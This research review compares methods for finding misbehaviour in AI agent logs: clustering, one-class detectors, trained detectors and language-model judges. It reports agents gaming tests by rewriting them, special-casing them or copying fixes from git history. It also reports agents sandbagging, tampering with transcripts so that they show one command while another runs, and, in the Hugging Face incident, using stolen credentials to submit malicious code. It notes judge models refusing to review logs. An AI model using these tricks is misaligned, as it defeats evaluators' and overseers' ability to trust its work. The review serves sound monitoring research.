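| Model | Score before | Score after | Running time before | Running time after |
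|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% | 376 s | 1,404 s |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 826 s | 2,947 s |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% | 838 s | 1,079 s |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% | 1,411 s | 1,033 s |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% | 2,314 s | 2,921 s |

MiniMax-M2.5 lost more than half its score and took almost four times as long, as one would expect if it had been copying. The other models' figures are weaker evidence of copying. All the scores are multiples of one-sixteenth, so OpenHands probably used Commit0-Lite, which has 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 went from eight solved tasks to three, and each of the others lost two. A model could easily lose two tasks by chance, and *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a single run on those 16 tasks gives wide confidence intervals. DeepSeek's model even got faster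 after the repair. Neubig takes the similar drops as a sign that several models used the history to some degree, which is plausible, but confirming it would require checking the logs.

The logs confirm this for MiniMax-M2.5, because they show the copying. This is the strongest result in favour of the method. People were already using the benchmark to rank models, and nobody had reported the leak until someone compared the models' actions.

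### Two known tricks found again

The researchers then tried Hodoscope on two logs that they knew contained cheating. One came from ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that no honest agent can pass. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built it by having a language model alter the tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the written instructions. In the "one-off" version, a test might expect 3 where the instructions call for 2. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require both answers. The agent is told that the instructions take priority and that it must not change the tests, so any passing run has cheated. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks based on SWE-bench and 54% of the conflicting ones.

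For Hodoscope, Zhong and colleagues compared about 26,000 of GPT-5's actions on these impossible tasks with about 7,000 on the original SWE-bench tasks. The map showed several separate patches of cheating. In one, the agent rewrote tests. In another, it added code that recognised a particular test and returned the answer needed to pass it. In a third, it stored hidden information between calls so that the same question could get two different answers. These match three of the four kinds of cheating that Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini had described. The Hodoscope paper does not list a patch for the fourth, in which the agent redefines "equals" so that every comparison succeeds.

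The other log came from iQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model whose developers had tested it on an outdated copy of SWE-bench that still contained the future fixes. The researchers compared its roughly 4,000 actions with about 8,000 from o3, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-Coder and a DeepSeek model. A group of `git log` commands stood out, though it had only 79 actions, or 2% of iQuest's total.

Zhong and colleagues call these rediscoveries blind, but they did the reviewing themselves and do not explain how they set aside what they knew. Two of them, Zhong and Raghunathan, had also created ImpossibleBench, so they would recognise a rewritten test quickly. The program did not use this knowledge, so its map and reading order are fair evidence that the suspicious actions stand out. The reviewers' speed, less than ten minutes and at most 12 actions per case, is weaker evidence, because a newcomer might take much longer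 to see what was wrong.

### How soon the first case appears

Zhong and colleagues used fixed rules to recognise the misbehaviour. On ImpossibleBench, an action counted as a hit if it edited a test file. On the other two, it counted if it ran one of several commands that inspect the project's history. They recorded where the first hit appeared in Hodoscope's reading order. They repeated this ten times for each log, using a random half of the actions and a new map each time.

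| | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in the target group | 940 | 26,375 | 4,006 |
| Hits among them | 163 (17.3%) | 297 (1.1%) | 132 (3.3%) |
| First hit, Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| First hit, random reading | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Hodoscope therefore reduced the reading by a factor of between 6 and 23. The figures for random reading are about what simple probability predicts. If M of N actions are hits, a person who reads in random order reaches the first one, on average, at place

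(N + 1) / (M + 1)

For Commit0 that is 941/164, or about 6.

In Commit0, MiniMax-M2.5 looked into the history in more than a sixth of its actions, so anyone who had read a handful of them would probably have come across the trick, but nobody had been reading them. Hodoscope made that more likely by giving people a reason to look at this model and this patch, but the case doesn't show that the leak was hard to find. ImpossibleBench is the better test of the ranking, because reading four actions is much less tedious than reading 91.

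Recognizing the first hit matters because the next one may come much later. The first 20 actions in Hodoscope's order contained an average of 5.6 hits on Commit0, but only 1.2 on ImpossibleBench and 1.3 on SWE-bench. This follows from the scoring rule, which moves to other parts of the map after showing an example. A reviewer who reads the fourth action on ImpossibleBench and mistakes it for an honest repair may not see another hit within the first 20.

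### Which parts of the method matter

Zhong and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. The numbers below are again the average place of the first hit.

| Version | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| No comparison with other groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| No use of density at all | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| No summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Older, weaker models for summaries and embeddings | 2 | 2 | 4 |
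| HDBSCAN | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random reading | 6 | 91 | 29 |

The method compares groups, but the comparison made a large difference in only one of the three cases. On Commit0 and SWE-bench, a version that started with the densest parts of the target group's own map did almost as well, because the cheating there was repetitive and repetitive actions form dense patches. On ImpossibleBench, the comparison moved the first hit from place 62 to place 4. The 62 is unstable, with a standard deviation of 72 over the ten repeats, so the size of the benefit is uncertain even in the case where it appeared largest.

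Picking actions only for variety, without regard to density, was worse than reading at random on all three logs. This method picks isolated points at the edges of the map first, and these were mostly harmless oddities. Intrusion detection had the same problem when it treated anything unusual as suspicious. In these logs, the cheating was common within its own group but unusual in other groups.

Summaries mattered most on SWE-bench, where leaving them out moved the first hit from place 3 to place 31, no better than chance. Without them, the embeddings presumably grouped actions by project and vocabulary, which is the task problem again. GPT-4o-mini and a 2024 embedding model did about as well as the newer models, so a team could probably run the method for much less than $35 per log.

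HDBSCAN did worse than Hodoscope on every log, even though the researchers used the known hits to choose the best minimum cluster size for each log (128, 256 and 2). A reviewer who doesn't already know the hits could not make that choice. The researchers think HDBSCAN failed because it showed that an action lay outside the other groups' clusters, but not whether it was a lone oddity or one of a hundred similar actions.

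However, this is not quite a test of ordinary clustering, because the researchers fitted HDBSCAN to the comparison groups and then ranked the target group's actions by how poorly they fitted. An approach closer to how people use a tool like Taxi would have clustered all the actions together, worked out what share of each group fell in each cluster, and read a few examples from the most lopsided clusters. That might well have done better, because it favours behaviour concentrated in one group.

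The evaluation also lacks an even simpler comparison, a table of the commands and file types that each model uses most, set beside the averages for the other models. Such a table might have revealed all three cases without any embeddings, because two involve git commands and the hits in the third are edits to files whose names or folders contain "test". A summary has a clearer advantage for tricks that have no telltale command, such as code that recognises a particular test. The fixed rules don't cover those tricks, which are too hard to define, so the rankings don't measure how well Hodoscope finds them.

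### How far the results can be trusted

Each ranking covers only the target group, which the researchers chose beforehand. For Commit0 they chose MiniMax-M2.5 because it was the best open-weight model at the time. A reviewer with no suspect in mind would have to check every group, but checking the top action for each of 15 models means reading only 15 actions, and checking the top three for each of the five models on SWE-bench adds another 15. Choosing the target in advance therefore makes the method look only slightly better than it is, though the effect would be larger with hundreds of agents.

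Zhong and colleagues point out that the fixed rules miss subtle cheating, so a reviewer might recognise misbehaviour earlier than the ranking suggests. But the rules for Commit0 and SWE-bench also count any `git log` command, including one that an agent runs to check its own last change. The first "confirmed" action might therefore be innocent, and a reviewer would have to read further to find the copying. On SWE-bench, the researchers also defined hits as the type of action that Hodoscope had surfaced, although an independent report had already described the same leak.

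Nobody knows how many harmless patches a reviewer would have to look through. Zhong and colleagues chose not to report precision, arguing that the program only proposes candidates and should be judged by how quickly a person reaches a real problem. That is reasonable for a log that contains a problem. In a clean log there is no problem to reach, and the reviewer can't tell whether 20 harmless actions are enough to stop. An experiment with outside reviewers and some logs free of cheating would answer this, and it would not be expensive.

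The method also depends on a suitable comparison group. It cannot detect a trick that every model uses equally often, and the signal is weaker when some of the comparison models use the trick too. In the invented example, if half of the other models read old versions as often as the target group, the difference would fall from 1.9 points to about 0.95. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but say that misbehaviour is often concentrated in practice. They suggest comparing new models with established ones or changing the conditions of the task.

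A study at Cursor, which makes a coding tool, illustrates both sides of that argument. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* compared scores on SWE-bench Pro before and after blocking access to the web and the project's history. Scores dropped by 14.1 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 20.7 for Cursor's own Composer 2.5, but by less than one for the older Opus 4.6. Comparing Opus 4.8 with Composer 2.5 might hide much of the cheating, since both looked up answers. Opus 4.6 would make a much better comparison group, but a reviewer would have to be lucky or well informed to choose it.

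Rare misbehaviour is harder to find, because an agent that cheats in a single run may leave only one or two points on the map, too few to form a patch. Zhong and colleagues say that any method based on distributions has this limitation, and that overcoming it would probably take further assumptions or some labels. Even the rarest behaviour in their tests made up 1.1% of the target group's actions, or nearly 300 edits to test files. The results therefore support using Hodoscope to find repeated misbehaviour, but give no reason to expect it to catch a single act of sabotage.

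### The judge that called it routine

The judge mistakenly labeled a `git log` command on SWE-bench as routine, which is understandable because Zhong and colleagues had shown it only that one action, copied from one of iQuest's runs. Most programmers would also call it routine if they saw it by itself. It becomes cheating because the Git history contains the answer and the agent goes on to use it.

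Jain found that a language model can spot the same trick when given more context and a more specific question. He gave an auditing agent the task description and full trajectory for each of 731 runs by Opus 4.8, without revealing whether the run had passed, and asked it whether the run had retrieved a known answer. The agent concluded that 9% of the runs had taken the fix from the project's history and 57% had found it on the public web. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also used an AI tool to search its old transcripts for cheating, and found models looking up walkthroughs and answers for cybersecurity challenges.

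In both studies, people had decided in advance to look for cheating, and Jain's auditor knew which kind, so the results are compatible with Zhong and colleagues' doubts about tricks that nobody has described to the judge. But the results also suggest that a broad instruction to look for retrieved answers may be enough, even if it doesn't describe the exact command. A reviewer who already suspects that answers have leaked should probably use a judge, and clustering is more useful to someone who has no suspicion yet.

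### Turning what people find into instructions for a judge

A person can also use the two approaches in sequence, first learning from clusters what the cheating looks like and then describing it to a judge. Zhong and colleagues tried this on ImpossibleBench. In less than ten minutes, they picked six actions from Hodoscope's map, including edits to tests and a hidden counter-like variable, and added a short explanation to most. They put these examples in the judge's prompt and had the judge score full trajectories by three agents.

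| Judge | AUC without examples | AUC with examples | True positive rate without | True positive rate with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.619 | 0.684 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.679 | 0.712 | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.905 | 0.907 | 70.6% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 0.967 | 0.926 | 86.0% | 58.0% |

The true positive rates are measured at a false positive rate of 5%. The examples helped the two weaker judges somewhat, although GPT-4o-mini still caught nothing at that rate. But they reduced the share of cheating runs that the best judge caught from 86% to 58%. Zhong and colleagues suspect that this judge could already recognize these patterns, and that the examples made it focus on them at the expense of its own reasoning.

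The researchers tried only one set of six examples, so a different selection might do less harm. They also didn't test the case where clustering should help most. The ordinary prompt already included the rule that modifying tests is never acceptable, and the examples mostly illustrated kinds of cheating that a capable model could work out for itself. A better test would include many runs with a trick that judges tend to miss, such as the leaked history. Until someone runs that test, it seems safer to keep a strong judge's original prompt and give it the new examples in a separate pass.

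### Showing a judge several trajectories at once

Comparing trajectories may also help a language model that reads them directly. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* with TRACE, a dataset of 517 coding trajectories. Of these, 249 are harmless and the rest show one or more of 54 categories of reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.5 generated these synthetic trajectories, and three software engineers checked them for realism and for the presence of a hack, rejecting about a fifth.

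In TRACE, judges received either one trajectory or a batch of five or ten, and had to identify which ones showed reward hacking. TRACE calls a batch a "cluster", but the trajectories in it are not grouped by similarity. The method doesn't use embeddings or group actions, and the judge's prompt lists examples of reward hacking, such as deleting tests. TRACE therefore tests comparison by a language model, not clustering or unsupervised monitoring.

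Comparing trajectories helped the judges considerably. The best judge, GPT-5.2, had a "Detection Rate" of 45% on single trajectories and 63% in batches. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 34 percentage points when it read ten at a time. Judges also got better at naming the right kind of hack, mostly when going from one trajectory to five, and less when going from five to ten. They named it more accurately when most of the batch was harmless, perhaps because a hack stands out more against ordinary work. This is encouraging for real logs, where most runs are usually harmless.

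The Detection Rate is a macro F1 score, the average of the F1 for hacked trajectories and the F1 for harmless ones, so it can differ widely from the share of hacks that a judge catches. If a judge sees 50 hacked and 50 harmless trajectories and flags only ten, all correctly, it catches 20% of the hacks. Its F1 is 0.33 for the hacked trajectories and 0.71 for the harmless ones, which gives a Detection Rate of 52%. On TRACE, a judge that never flagged anything would score about 33%. GPT-5.2's 45% on single trajectories is therefore a poor result, and its 63% in batches is only moderately good.

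The prompt's wording may also explain some of the gap between the two settings. The published prompt has the judge compare several trajectories and find the outliers, which makes little sense when there is only one. The judge might have scored higher with a prompt written for single trajectories. But TRACE does seem to be difficult. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) gave judges one trajectory at a time, with a prompt written for that purpose. Four of the judges were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on TRACE and MALT, another set of agent runs, than on the other data.

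Batching didn't remove the judges' main weakness. Averaged over all batch sizes, they were fairly good at naming mechanical tricks, such as rewriting tests, but poor at naming tricks that a judge can recognize only by understanding what the user wanted, such as padding code to look more thorough. Deshpande and colleagues also found that judges often excused a hack if the user in the transcript had accepted the result or the agent had openly admitted the shortcut.

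The batches in TRACE mix unrelated tasks because each trajectory has its own invented scenario. With real logs, a monitor could instead give the judge several attempts at the same task, or several actions from one distinctive region of Hodoscope's map. A batch in which 20 agents write a function and one copies it from the project's history gives the judge much more evidence than a single `git log` command.

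## How do label-free detectors compare with trained detectors and language-model judges?

The Hodoscope experiments showed that unlabelled logs can reveal cheating, but they did not show how much more a reviewer would find with labels. Several studies of ordinary agent mistakes allow that comparison, and their results differ widely. On one benchmark, detectors without labels did little better than guessing, while on another, plain k-means was right about 85% of the time. Much of the difference comes from what each study counts as a failure.

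### Twenty-five detectors on the same logs

For MAADBench, Ma and colleagues had teams of agents play escape rooms. To solve a puzzle, the agents pick out the real clue from fakes, solve the maths or coding problem in it, find the right instrument and add the answer to the instrument's reading. A program generates each puzzle and its solution, so it can mark every action as right or wrong without a human reader. The comparison uses 17,180 actions, of which 19.7% are wrong. Ma and colleagues held out a fifth of the actions for testing.

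| Setting | What the detector learns from | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised | No labels | 0.60 (a Gemma language model without examples) |
| One-class | Normal actions only | 0.70 (DOMINANT, which treats the log as a graph) |
| Semi-supervised | Labels for 5% of the wrong actions | 0.80 (DeepSAD and G-Safeguard) |
| Supervised | Full labels | 0.88 (XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees) |

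In the unsupervised setting, only the language models detected a useful signal. Their AUCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.60, and larger models were not clearly better. One-class results depended heavily on the method. TAM, which also works on graphs, scored 0.42, worse than random guessing.

The best supervised detector scores 0.88 and the best unsupervised one scores 0.60, a gap of 0.28. On ADBench, a collection of tabular datasets, the gap is about 0.20. One likely reason for the wider gap is that an agent's wrong action can look almost exactly like a right one. In one MAADBench puzzle, a thermometer reads 88 °C and the clue gives an increase of 1,000,016 kelvin, so the new reading should be 1,000,104 °C. If an agent answers 1,000,094, its action has the same format and nearly the same text as the correct one, so a detector would have to do the addition to find the error.

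A few labels closed most of the gap. Trained with about 135 examples of wrong actions, 5% of those in the training data, the best supervised detector reached an AUC of 0.80. But collecting 135 examples can take a lot of work. About a fifth of MAADBench actions are wrong, so a person checking them at random would have to read about 690 to find that many. If one action in 1,000 were wrong, the person would have to read about 135,000. The supervised detectors were also tested on the same five models and kinds of puzzle they were trained on, so their scores may not hold for a kind of failure that is missing from the training data.

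A language-model detector cost roughly a hundred times as much as a conventional one. When given no examples, it also scored lower than DOMINANT, although DOMINANT needs actions known to be normal. Ma and colleagues suggest running a cheap detector on all actions and a language model only on selected ones.

The hardest errors to detect were in choosing which puzzle to solve next, where the average AUC across methods was 0.51. Such a choice can look sensible at the time but make the room unsolvable several moves later. When one error led to others, detectors were slightly more likely to miss the original error than an isolated one, but better at catching errors in the middle of the chain. A reviewer who starts from an alarm may therefore have to read earlier parts of the log to find the cause.

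Detection also depended on which model had produced the log. The largest Gemma model's AUC varied by nearly 0.38 between logs from different models, even with examples in its prompt. DeepSeek-R1's errors were generally the easiest to find and those of the GPT models the hardest. A developer who tests a detector on one model's logs could therefore badly misjudge how well it will work on another's.

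### Failures that change the shape of a run

Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) got much better results in an earlier study, *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*. They collected runs from two multi-agent systems, one that answers questions about the stock market and one that researches and writes documents. They described each run by 16 features, including its duration and the number of steps, tools and tokens (words or parts of words) it used.

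These are the results for the stock market system. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's reported precision and recall and do not appear in the paper.

| Detector | Accuracy | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision if 1% of runs were bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on labels (XGBoost) | 98.0% | 97.0% | 0.4% | 73% |
| One-class (SVDD) | 96.5% | 96.3% | 3.3% | 23% |
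| K-means | 85.3% | 95.4% | 31% | 3% |

One-class detection is almost as accurate as a trained detector, but its false positive rate is about nine times as high. This difference matters little in this dataset, where 62% of runs are bad. If only 1% of runs were bad, most of the one-class detector's alarms would be false, and k-means would raise about 32 false alarms for every real one. XGBoost's false positive rate is uncertain because it is based on one false alarm in about 270 normal runs.

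On the writing system, the accuracies were 95% for XGBoost, 90% for SVDD and 83% for k-means.

This test is easier than MAADBench for several reasons, the most important being how Pathak and colleagues defined a failure. A script labelled a run as anomalous if it contained an error, departed from the path an expert expected, or used any agent or tool more than once. The detectors' inputs included the number of steps and tools each run had used. If an agent looks up a stock price twice, the repeated call makes the run a failure by definition and also raises its tool count. Unsurprisingly, the counts of tools, steps and agents were among the most useful features.

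Another difference is that Pathak and colleagues classify whole runs, while a MAADBench detector has to find the individual wrong action. Accuracy and AUC also aren't comparable, because accuracy depends on the base rate. A detector that flags every run would be 62% accurate on the stock market data, and one that flags nothing would be 80% accurate on MAADBench, but both would have an AUC of 0.5.

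K-means flagged runs in small or sparse clusters. It also used labels indirectly, because Pathak and colleagues tuned its settings on labelled validation runs.

The few failures that the detectors missed are probably the most relevant to monitoring, because an agent that quietly takes a shortcut would look much like them. XGBoost missed 13 of the 438 bad stock market runs in the test, and SVDD missed those and three more. According to Pathak and colleagues, such failures tended to follow a short but wrong path, without repeated calls or errors.

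### Is the detector only measuring length?

Pathak and colleagues' results leave unclear how much a detector adds to a simple count of steps. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested this in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, using τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated airline or shop customers. A run succeeds if the database is in the right state at the end. Of 660 runs, 64 succeeded. Most of the others failed because the agent stopped too early, often after handing the customer over to a human.

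Their main detector uses the model's activations, the numbers inside the model at the moment it chooses its next action. The method is one-class detection, with the successful runs as the trusted ones. For each step it computes

z = |(h − μ) / σ| / √d

where h is the list of activations, μ and σ are their averages and standard deviations in trusted runs, and d is the length of the list. With only two activations, lying 3 and 4 standard deviations from their averages, z would be 5/√2, or about 3.5. The score of a run is the z of its most unusual step.

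| Signal | AUC | AUC after removing the effect of length |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.787 | 0.679 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 | – |
| Repeated cycles of actions | 0.670 | – |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 | – |
| Distance of the text from trusted runs | 0.551 | 0.543 |
| Language-model judge | 0.433 | – |

Counting steps beat every method here except the activations, even though it requires no understanding of what the agent did. A complicated detector may therefore do well just because its score rises with length. This is especially a risk when the score comes from the most unusual step, because a longer run has more chances to contain an unusual step even if nothing is wrong.

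To check for this, Naagarajan and Streif fitted a line that predicts each run's score from the logarithm of its length, and kept only the difference between the actual and predicted scores. If runs of a certain length typically score 2.0 and one of them scores 2.6, its corrected score is 0.6. The correction removed more than a third of the activations' advantage over guessing, but they were still informative. The text distance was barely better than guessing even before the correction.

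Length is also an unreliable signal. Failing airline runs tended to be longer than successful ones, so transcript length had an AUC of 0.740 there, but in the shop its AUC was 0.456 because failing runs were slightly shorter. Cheating could easily shorten a run, so a monitor that treats long runs as suspicious could rank cheating runs among the safest. On Commit0, for example, MiniMax-M2.5 took about a quarter as long when it could copy answers.

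In another set of τ-bench runs, the text distance had an AUC of 0.805 when GPT-4o played the customer and 0.547 when a local open model did, while the activations scored about 0.8 in both cases. Embeddings of an agent's conversations can evidently depend heavily on who the agent is talking to.

Labels added little in Naagarajan and Streif's study. Combining activations, text distance and tool errors with equal weights gave an AUC of 0.859, and choosing the weights with labelled failures raised it only to 0.862. This small gain contrasts with the large gap on MAADBench and suggests that a good signal can reduce the need for labels. They contrast their approach with detectors that they say need many labelled failures to score well, including Trajectory Guard, a lightweight detector that takes the order of actions into account.

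The activation detector remained useful even when about 30% of the trusted runs were really failures, and five trusted runs were enough for a stable reference. But someone has to collect new trusted runs whenever the agent changes, and recording activations requires access to the model's internals. A company that uses a model through an API usually has only the text and the actions.

Even with activations, false alarms remain a problem. At a false positive rate of 10%, Naagarajan and Streif report a precision of 25% if 5% of runs fail and 6% if 1% fail. These figures imply that the detector catches a little over 60% of failures. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using it to decide which runs people should read first, not to replace them.

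The judge did worst. Naagarajan and Streif asked Mistral-24B, a fairly small open model, whether each run had succeeded, and it labeled 99% of them failures. Because about 90% of the runs had failed, those answers were right roughly nine times out of ten. But the probabilities the judge gave did not rank failed runs above successful ones, so its AUC was below 0.5. Stronger judges might do better, though they cite a study of a successor benchmark in which none of 25 combinations of judge and prompt had an AUC above 0.65. A judge given only the conversation may lack the evidence to tell success from failure, because both kinds of run can end with the same polite message.

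### Mistakes and misbehaviour

The agents in all of these benchmarks make mistakes, such as miscalculating, repeating themselves or giving up, but they don't deliberately misbehave. An AUC of 0.6 or 0.8 on this data therefore does not measure the chance of detecting sabotage.

In some ways, misbehaviour is likely to be harder to detect than honest mistakes. Naagarajan and Streif take their trusted runs from those that succeeded, so a run that passed by cheating could be among them. An agent that wants to avoid notice may also choose actions that look ordinary, which an agent making an honest mistake has no reason to do.

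But misbehaviour can also be easier to recognise than a subtle mistake. A reader has to redo the calculation to find a wrong temperature in an escape room, whereas anyone can see that an edit that makes a grading program accept every answer is wrong. A judge that does badly on subtle mistakes may therefore still be good at finding blatant cheating.

### Judges on labelled misbehaviour

In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested judges on MALT, a set of agent logs in which people working for METR had labelled misbehaviour. They repeated METR's earlier tests with two of the original judges, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and added newer judges, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8.

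At a false positive rate of 5%, the best judges caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. In one case that every judge caught, OpenAI's o3 had to write a program for a coding contest. It edited a software library that it shared with the grader so that every submission would pass. The judges could also read o3's reasoning, where it had written that the official scorer would now accept everything. This presumably made the case easier to catch than it would be from a log of actions alone.

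The sandbagging result warrants more caution. Hall and Thompson explain that researchers typically create sandbagging cases by instructing a model to sabotage a task, then editing the instruction out of its reasoning. An agent that deliberately underperforms without being told to might leave different traces.

These results are far better than those of the judges on MAADBench and τ-bench. The judges that produced them were much stronger models, but they also had an easier task, because the evidence of reward hacking is often in the transcript itself. For a judge with enough context and a clear description of the misbehaviour, the main problem is false alarms.

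OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary of the study, reports that GPT-5 caught 98% of reward hacking, that judges caught 71–81% of sandbagging, and that there were 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, a precision of 40%. With a false positive rate of 5%, that precision would mean that roughly 3% to 4% of the runs in the log were bad. If only 1% were bad, precision for reward hacking would fall to about 17%, even with a judge that catches 98% of cases.

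Hall and Thompson conclude that the judges they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case, but are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. An estimate can correct for false alarms without anyone finding out which alarms are false. If a judge flags a share q of all runs, and its true and false positive rates are t and f, the share of bad runs is

p = (q − f) / (t − f)

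Suppose the judge flags 7% of runs, with a true positive rate t of 98% and a false positive rate f of 5%. The estimated share of runs with misbehaviour, p, is then 2/93, or about 2.2%. This estimate is reliable only if the error rates are accurate for these runs. If f is really 6%, the estimate drops to 1.1%. When misbehaviour is rare, a small error in f can halve or double the estimate, so someone has to label enough recent runs to measure f well.

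A language-model judge can also refuse to review the logs, as Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 did when Hall and Thompson gave them METR's original prompt. A different prompt might have fixed this, but Hall and Thompson kept the wording to compare their results with METR's.

### Reading the logs of the Hugging Face attack

In the Hugging Face incident, investigators relied on language models to read the logs of a real attack. METR's team of three spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had the 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. Analysis agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, which cost about $400,000 in API credits. That would be around $300 per transcript if all of it had been spent on transcripts.

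Most of the systematic searching consisted of twelve sweeps through all the transcripts. In each sweep, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents, and rated each example from 1 to 5 for importance or interest. Other agents then read the highest-rated examples and a random selection of the rest, and wrote reports.

A sweep for deception missed an important trick, which was to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. The investigators found it during follow-up work and then wrote a new sweep for transcript tampering. Follow-up work on that sweep found at least 96 successful cases. GPT-5.6 Sol found many examples once it had a specific question, but someone first had to know that the question was worth asking, which is much the same limitation that Zhong and colleagues describe.

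The investigators also asked an agent to look for anything interesting. Many of its claims were wrong, but it found some real conflicts between agents. An open-ended search by a language model can therefore suggest leads, as clustering does, but people have to check them just as carefully.

The analysis agents made errors that a reasonable human researcher probably would not have made. One left a large amount of data out of an early figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and the analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive.

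GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, running about 5% of the agents. METR did not see it lie during the investigation, but could not rule out that it had and was not confident of detecting lies. A judge from another developer would reduce this risk, but could make errors of its own.

Reading also remained a bottleneck, even though the agents did most of it. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators didn't have time to read much of the output from several sweeps. METR still thinks the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI.

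Choosing which transcripts to read mattered as much as reading them. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, but these contained only about 30% of the activity related to the attack. A simple text search for the message board's location then produced 1,196 transcripts, and the combined set captured a little over 90% of the activity on the board. No judge reading only the first set could have found the missing activity, but the text search recovered most of it once people knew what the agents had in common.

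### Which method to use, and in what order

The methods suit different situations, and a developer can use several of them on the same log.

| Method | What it needs | Most useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering with a comparison group | A second set of runs | Finding repeated tricks that nobody has described | Misses isolated acts and tricks that every group uses |
| One-class detection | Trusted runs | Ranking a large log cheaply | Flags harmless novelty, and may only be measuring length |
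| Trained detector | Labelled failures | Catching known failures in large numbers | May miss new kinds of failure |
| Language-model judge | A clear question and a budget | Recognising misbehaviour that is visible in the log | Expensive, with many false alarms when misbehaviour is rare |

One way to combine detectors and judges is to rank all runs with a low-compute detector and send only the most suspicious to a judge. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 runs are bad, that the detector catches 63% of them with a false positive rate of 10%, as Naagarajan and Streif's figures imply, and that the judge catches 98% with a false positive rate of 5%.

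| | Judge reads everything | Cheap detector, then judge |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the judge reads | 100,000 | 10,530 |
| Bad runs found | 980 | 617 |
| False alarms | 4,950 | 495 |
| Precision | 17% | 55% |

The combination cuts the amount the judge has to read by almost 90% and makes the alarms much more reliable, but it misses more than a third of the bad runs. It may still be acceptable for finding out which kinds of cheating occur, because a common trick will probably still appear among the 617, but it would be a poor choice for catching a single act of sabotage.

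These numbers are optimistic. The calculation combines results from a detector tested on mistakes and a judge tested on reward hacking, and it treats their errors as independent. In practice, both may flag the same unusual but harmless runs, which would leave more false alarms.

Clustering is useful both before and after the judge runs. Beforehand, it can reveal tricks that a written rule could catch or the judge could check for in a separate pass. The pass is separate because adding Hodoscope's examples to the main prompt made the strongest judge worse. Afterwards, clustering can group the judge's alarms so that a reviewer reads a few examples of each pattern instead of all 1,112 alarms.

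The runs that the detector did not flag also need some checking. In this example, 370 of those 89,470 runs are bad. A person who reads 200 at random would expect to find fewer than one bad run. But if the judge checks a random 5,000, it should flag about 20 bad runs and raise about 250 false alarms. This adds almost half to the judge's workload, but it gives the developer a rough estimate of how many bad runs the detector misses, and perhaps a few examples of them.

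## Which kinds of misbehaviour leave a trace in the actions?

Checking a random sample of unflagged runs helps only if their logs contain evidence of what went wrong. In several of the best results so far, a judge could read the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. Many logs leave out the reasoning, and agents don't always write down what they intend. Reward hacking is much easier to detect from the actions alone than sabotage or evaluation gaming.

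### How much evidence the actions contain

In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) collected 331 command-line tasks whose graders an agent can fool. They told Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to look for ways to pass without solving the task as intended, which produced 3,632 hacks. A GPT-5.4 judge then scored three versions of each hack, along with 2,352 honest runs.

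| What the judge saw of each hack | AUC | True positive rate at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and actions | 0.97 | 82% |
| Actions, with reasoning rewritten to remove mentions of hacking | 0.95 | 62% |
| Actions and results only | 0.92 | 44% |

Without the reasoning, the judge caught only about half as many hacks at a false positive rate of 5%, although its AUC barely changed.

Some of the drop between these versions comes from removing the instruction to hack, which the first version still contained, rather than from removing the reasoning. The honest runs apparently kept their reasoning throughout, since their average score is the same in all three comparisons. Nobody knows how well the judge would have separated hacks from honest runs if both had contained only actions.

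Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, trained a small detector on labelled runs from the same dataset. Its AUC was 0.95 with the reasoning and 0.62 without it. The 0.62 mainly reflects how much the detector relied on the reasoning, because it was trained on runs that included it. A new detector trained on actions alone had an AUC of 0.76 and caught 23% of hacks at a false positive rate of 5%.

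The hacks this second detector caught often contained commands for inspecting the grader, such as a search for files with "check" or "verify" in their names. The hacks it missed consisted mostly of `ls`, `cat` and `grep`, which honest agents constantly use to look through files. A clustering program that works from commands would probably have the same difficulty.

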